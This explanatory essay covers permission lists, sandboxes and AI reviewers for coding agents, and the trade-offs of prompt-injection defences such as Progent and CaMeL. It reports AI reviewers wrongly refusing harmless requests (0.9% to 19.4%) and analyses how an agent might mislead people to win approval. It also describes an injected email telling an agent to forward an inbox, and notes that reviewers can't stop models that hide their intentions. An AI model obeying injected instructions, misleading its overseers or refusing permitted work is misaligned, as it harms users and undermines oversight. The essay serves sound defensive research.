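Developers already restrict software agents with lists of what is permitted, so these agents offer field evidence about the good options that such lists rule out. Developers often confine a coding agent, which writes programs and runs commands on a computer, to a sandbox where it can work freely, and require approval for anything outside. By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).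 When Codex needs to go further, the user can approve one action or, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, that type of action for the whole session.

Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change and command. *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this behavior "purposefully conservative" but says it prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

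Users can reduce the number of questions by permitting every command that begins with certain words. A rule for `cargo test`, which runs a program's tests, is fairly narrow, but a rule for `python` lets the agent run any Python program. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for Codex users, recommends narrow rules and warns that broad ones often "erase the very boundary" they are supposed to respect.

Permitting an action is different from permitting its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The request looks routine, but a user who approves it approves all the code in that file, unseen. Similarly, a command that uploads code to a shared repository is harmless if the repository is private but may leak company secrets if it is public. Turner's whitelist is meant to check the result itself, whereas someone who writes a list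 of permitted commands has to predict their results.

Lists of tools can be more precise, because a tool such as "send email" has named arguments that a program can check. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses this to protect agents from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, who wants the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to Slack. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Progent's list permits reading the last 20 emails and sending a Slack message to Alice's account. It has no entry for sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt and tells the agent to continue the task by other means.

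Even an exact list of this kind doesn't control every effect. If an agent is allowed to book hotels, a dishonest listing could lead it to choose a worse one, and the list would still permit the booking. Shi and colleagues treat such attacks as outside the scope of their defence and excluded two of them from their tests.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, also controls the flow of data. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task. Another reads the emails and web pages but can't use tools. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from, and before each tool call it checks whether data from that source may go to the call's destination. An instruction in an email can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never receives the email.

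### How many tasks the agents still complete

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Shi and colleagues found that Progent cut the success rate of attacks on the same benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

Later comparisons by developers of rival systems are less favourable. The first row below comes from *AgentSys* (2026), which used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The other rows come from *Agent-Sentry* (2026).

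| Defence | Benchmark | Tasks completed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 30.0% | 100% |
| CaMeL | Agent-Sentry Bench | 31.0% | 99.3% |
| Progent | Agent-Sentry Bench | 69.2% | 97.7% |
| Progent | Native-Trace Bench | 93.7% | 88.4% |
| Agent-Sentry | Agent-Sentry Bench | 95.1% | 94.3% |

*Agent-Sentry* attributes Progent's lower completion rate to a structural limit of allowlists. But the comparison appears to have used one fixed allowlist for each agent, whereas Shi and colleagues designed Progent to write a new one for each task and revise it as the task proceeds. Some of the loss may therefore come from using allowlists that weren't written for the task.

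CaMeL's low scores have causes besides caution. Its planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of that output, which is probably hard for a small model. It is harder still if the output's format is undocumented. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, found that the system needed such documentation to complete a reasonable share of tasks. An ordinary agent can do without it because it reads the output and adapts.

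Planning ahead also takes more computing. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), agents operated a computer through its screen. On 17 tasks, the models wrote about 13,000 tokens (the small units of text that language models process) without a defence and 456,000 with CaMeL. The difference is partly because the defended agents were allowed more attempts, up to five per task. But most of their output came from the planner, which had to write long plans covering everything the screen might show.

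*CapLite* (2026) shows that a strict defence can use fewer tokens than no defence. With small language models, CapLite used 17,100 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent and 93,700 for CaMeL. CapLite stopped every attack and CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935, but under attack each completed only about 29% of the tasks. Progent completed 40.6% and let through 676 attacks. At least for these small models, the defences that completed more tasks were also less secure.

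Better design can recover some of the lost tasks. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how the arrangement of agents and tools affects this loss. Systems that balanced direct communication between agents with keeping their information separate did better, but rearrangement helped only up to a point. The paper suggests working next on safe ways to release restricted data, which would amount to making exceptions to the list.

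A person can also make exceptions. *SPIDES* (2026), a defence for agents that use web browsers, measured how many more tasks an agent completes when it is allowed to ask for more approvals. Its simulated user always distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones, which real users often fail to do.

### People who approve almost everything

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence that users approve carelessly. Better evidence comes from a study in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code and, partway through, saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the request early and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The testers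 weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the decline during a session suggests that frequent requests wear out people's attention.

Asking such a person barely changes the threshold for acting. If a reviewer approves every good action and stops a share *c* of the bad ones, the agent should ask when

*p* > (1 − *c*)*L*/[(1 − *c*)*L* + *G*]

and go ahead if the reviewer agrees. For *L* = 99, *G* = 1 and *c* = 0.136, the threshold is 98.8%, compared with 99% for an agent that doesn't ask. The kitchen robot would still lose points by asking about the 300 jobs with a 98% chance of success and doing those its owner approved.

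Many users turn off permission questions altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. About 48% of active users of the command-line version have written rules that allow any command or have roughly that effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it.

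Approval can therefore be a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. An agent that learned its whitelist from approvals would also learn from those given out of habit or fatigue. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Dhanorkar et al., 2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved some of their supervision from before an action to after it, which is reasonable if they can undo the result.

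Both companies now offer a second AI model as the reviewer. In August 2026, Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The reviewer blocks actions that it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Everything else goes ahead, so actions that no rule covers are now allowed by default, where previously the user was asked to approve them. However, the reviewer ignores rules as broad as the one for `python`.

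In Anthropic's study, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. With *c* = 0.89, the threshold for asking falls to about 92%, and the kitchen robot could profitably attempt 500 of the 600 jobs it had refused. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who choose manual approval may do different work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

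Trębacz and colleagues kept Codex's sandbox and had the AI reviewer judge actions that would go outside it. Of 10,000 actions in an illustrative sample from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Without the reviewer, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, so it had to stop and ask only three times. In separate tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantee and can't be relied on to stop a model that hides its intentions.

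### Refusing harmless requests

An AI reviewer also refuses some requests it should approve. In Trębacz and colleagues' tests, the reviewer, a GPT-5.4 model, approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved and refused the other 0.9%. The rate of wrongful refusal is probably lower, because users sometimes approve things they shouldn't. But if a long job needs 100 approvals, and each has an independent 0.9% chance of refusal, the agent has about a 60% chance of being refused at least once.

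Models refuse more often when harmless and problematic tasks look alike. In AgentAbstain, which uses paired tasks, recent models may have refused up to 19.4% of the tasks they should have carried out. Most of Codex's requests were mundane, so the two rates come from different kinds of work.

The loss from a refusal also depends on what the agent can do next. An agent that learns why an action was off limits can often try something else, whereas a refusal without a reason may end the task. At OpenAI, Codex tried something else in more than half of the cases in which its reviewer refused.

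### Whether good judgement makes the list redundant

In the 2018 discussion of Turner's whitelist, one participant argued that an AI able to make money or win a war acceptably wouldn't need a list. The examples show how much such an AI would have to know about its user's values. To make money, it may exploit certain quirks of the stock market but mustn't hack a bank, and its product may influence elections only in legitimate ways. In a war, it has to protect civilians without making human shields an unbeatable tactic.

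TurnTrout defended the list as a backup and also replied that extreme solutions tend to have large side effects, so limiting side effects also limits how badly a mistaken goal can turn out.

Another participant, who had helped write the 2016 agenda, suggested a compromise. The AI could list a plan's effects in terms people understand, score them cautiously, and check that the plan has no consequences that the list doesn't explain. For a war, this participant thought it would be better to give the AI specific military objectives. The first participant doubted that any score short of a full account of human values could accept useful gadgets and reject ones that might catch fire.

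The objection is convincing for a task as broad as making money. Nobody could list every legitimate way to run a business, and a short list would rule out most of them. But a list can still be useful when the AI has good judgement. Suppose the AI's judgement lets through 2% of harmful actions and a separate list lets through 10%. Together they let through 0.2% if their errors are independent. The errors are more likely to be independent if an ordinary program enforces the list than if the AI interprets it.

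OpenAI's recent guidance for its models relies more on judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, says that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle "situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and the new version rests on five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully live up to the new version.

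The new version still covers side effects and gives clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). But the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects has moved from the root level, which only OpenAI can change, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi regrets this change, though he reports Claude Opus's assessment that it has no practical effect, given what users could already do. The model should also check with people when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection.

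This is close to what the 2018 objection called for, an AI that avoids bad side effects because it understands what people want. Yet OpenAI still runs Codex in a sandbox with a list of permitted exceptions. In practice, the list is the backup Turner proposed, because OpenAI doesn't fully trust Codex's judgement.

### Lowering the cost

Permitting routine work in advance is often the easiest improvement. If too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI advises users to add the particular folders and commands they need, so that the reviewer doesn't have to keep approving the same requests. This works for recurring tasks, but a permission that suited one task may not suit the next, a problem that *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes in earlier research.

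Making actions reversible has a larger effect on the threshold. If the kitchen robot can undo most of the damage from a bad job, so that *L* falls from 99 to 4, it can act on anything with more than an 80% chance of success, and would do 900 of the 1,000 jobs without asking. For the same reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether the user could recover from the action. It also recommends separating two kinds of refusal. A user who won't let an agent read a password file may let it finish the task another way, or may want it to avoid anything that requires the password.

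Another option is to ask users to approve whole plans, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists among the ways to reduce fatigue. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design, but they are evidently reading them.

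The list can also grow as the agent works. After Progent's agent receives new information, a language model proposes changes to its list of permitted tool calls. A separate program, called an SMT solver, then checks by logic whether the new list permits any call that the old one didn't. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that list *P* permits, Progent adopts a new list *P′* automatically when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

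Any other change needs approval. In the email example, the agent needs approval to read recent emails and post to Slack, but not to narrow its Slack permission to Alice's account. Only 6% of proposed changes in Shi and colleagues' tests expanded the list, so a person would have had few to check. When someone did check them, along with the first version of the list, no attack succeeded. Automatically rejecting all expansions was safer than accepting them all, but the agent completed more tasks when it could expand its list than when the list stayed fixed.

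TurnTrout worried that a fixed whitelist might leave people stuck in a future that was tolerable but worse than it could have been. His remedy, an agent that proposes additions and is indifferent to whether people accept them, is hard to build. If the agent expects to score *V* after a "yes" and a lower score *U* after a "no", it has a reason to win approval by misleading people. The designer could remove this incentive by adding *V* − *U* to the agent's score after a "no", so that it scores *V* either way. But then the agent gains by asking even when the answer is sure to be "no", and it gains most by proposing enormous changes that nobody would accept.

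The designer could instead deduct *V* − *U* after a "yes", so that the agent scores *U* either way. The agent then has no reason to manipulate anyone, but it also has no reason to ask, so a separate rule would have to trigger the question, for example whenever one missing entry blocks 20 otherwise promising plans. The agent also has no reason to explain the proposal well, so a person might still approve something harmful by mistake. Turner expected even very careful people to make such mistakes, and wanted the agent to notice when they might not have meant what they approved and to check with them before making the change.
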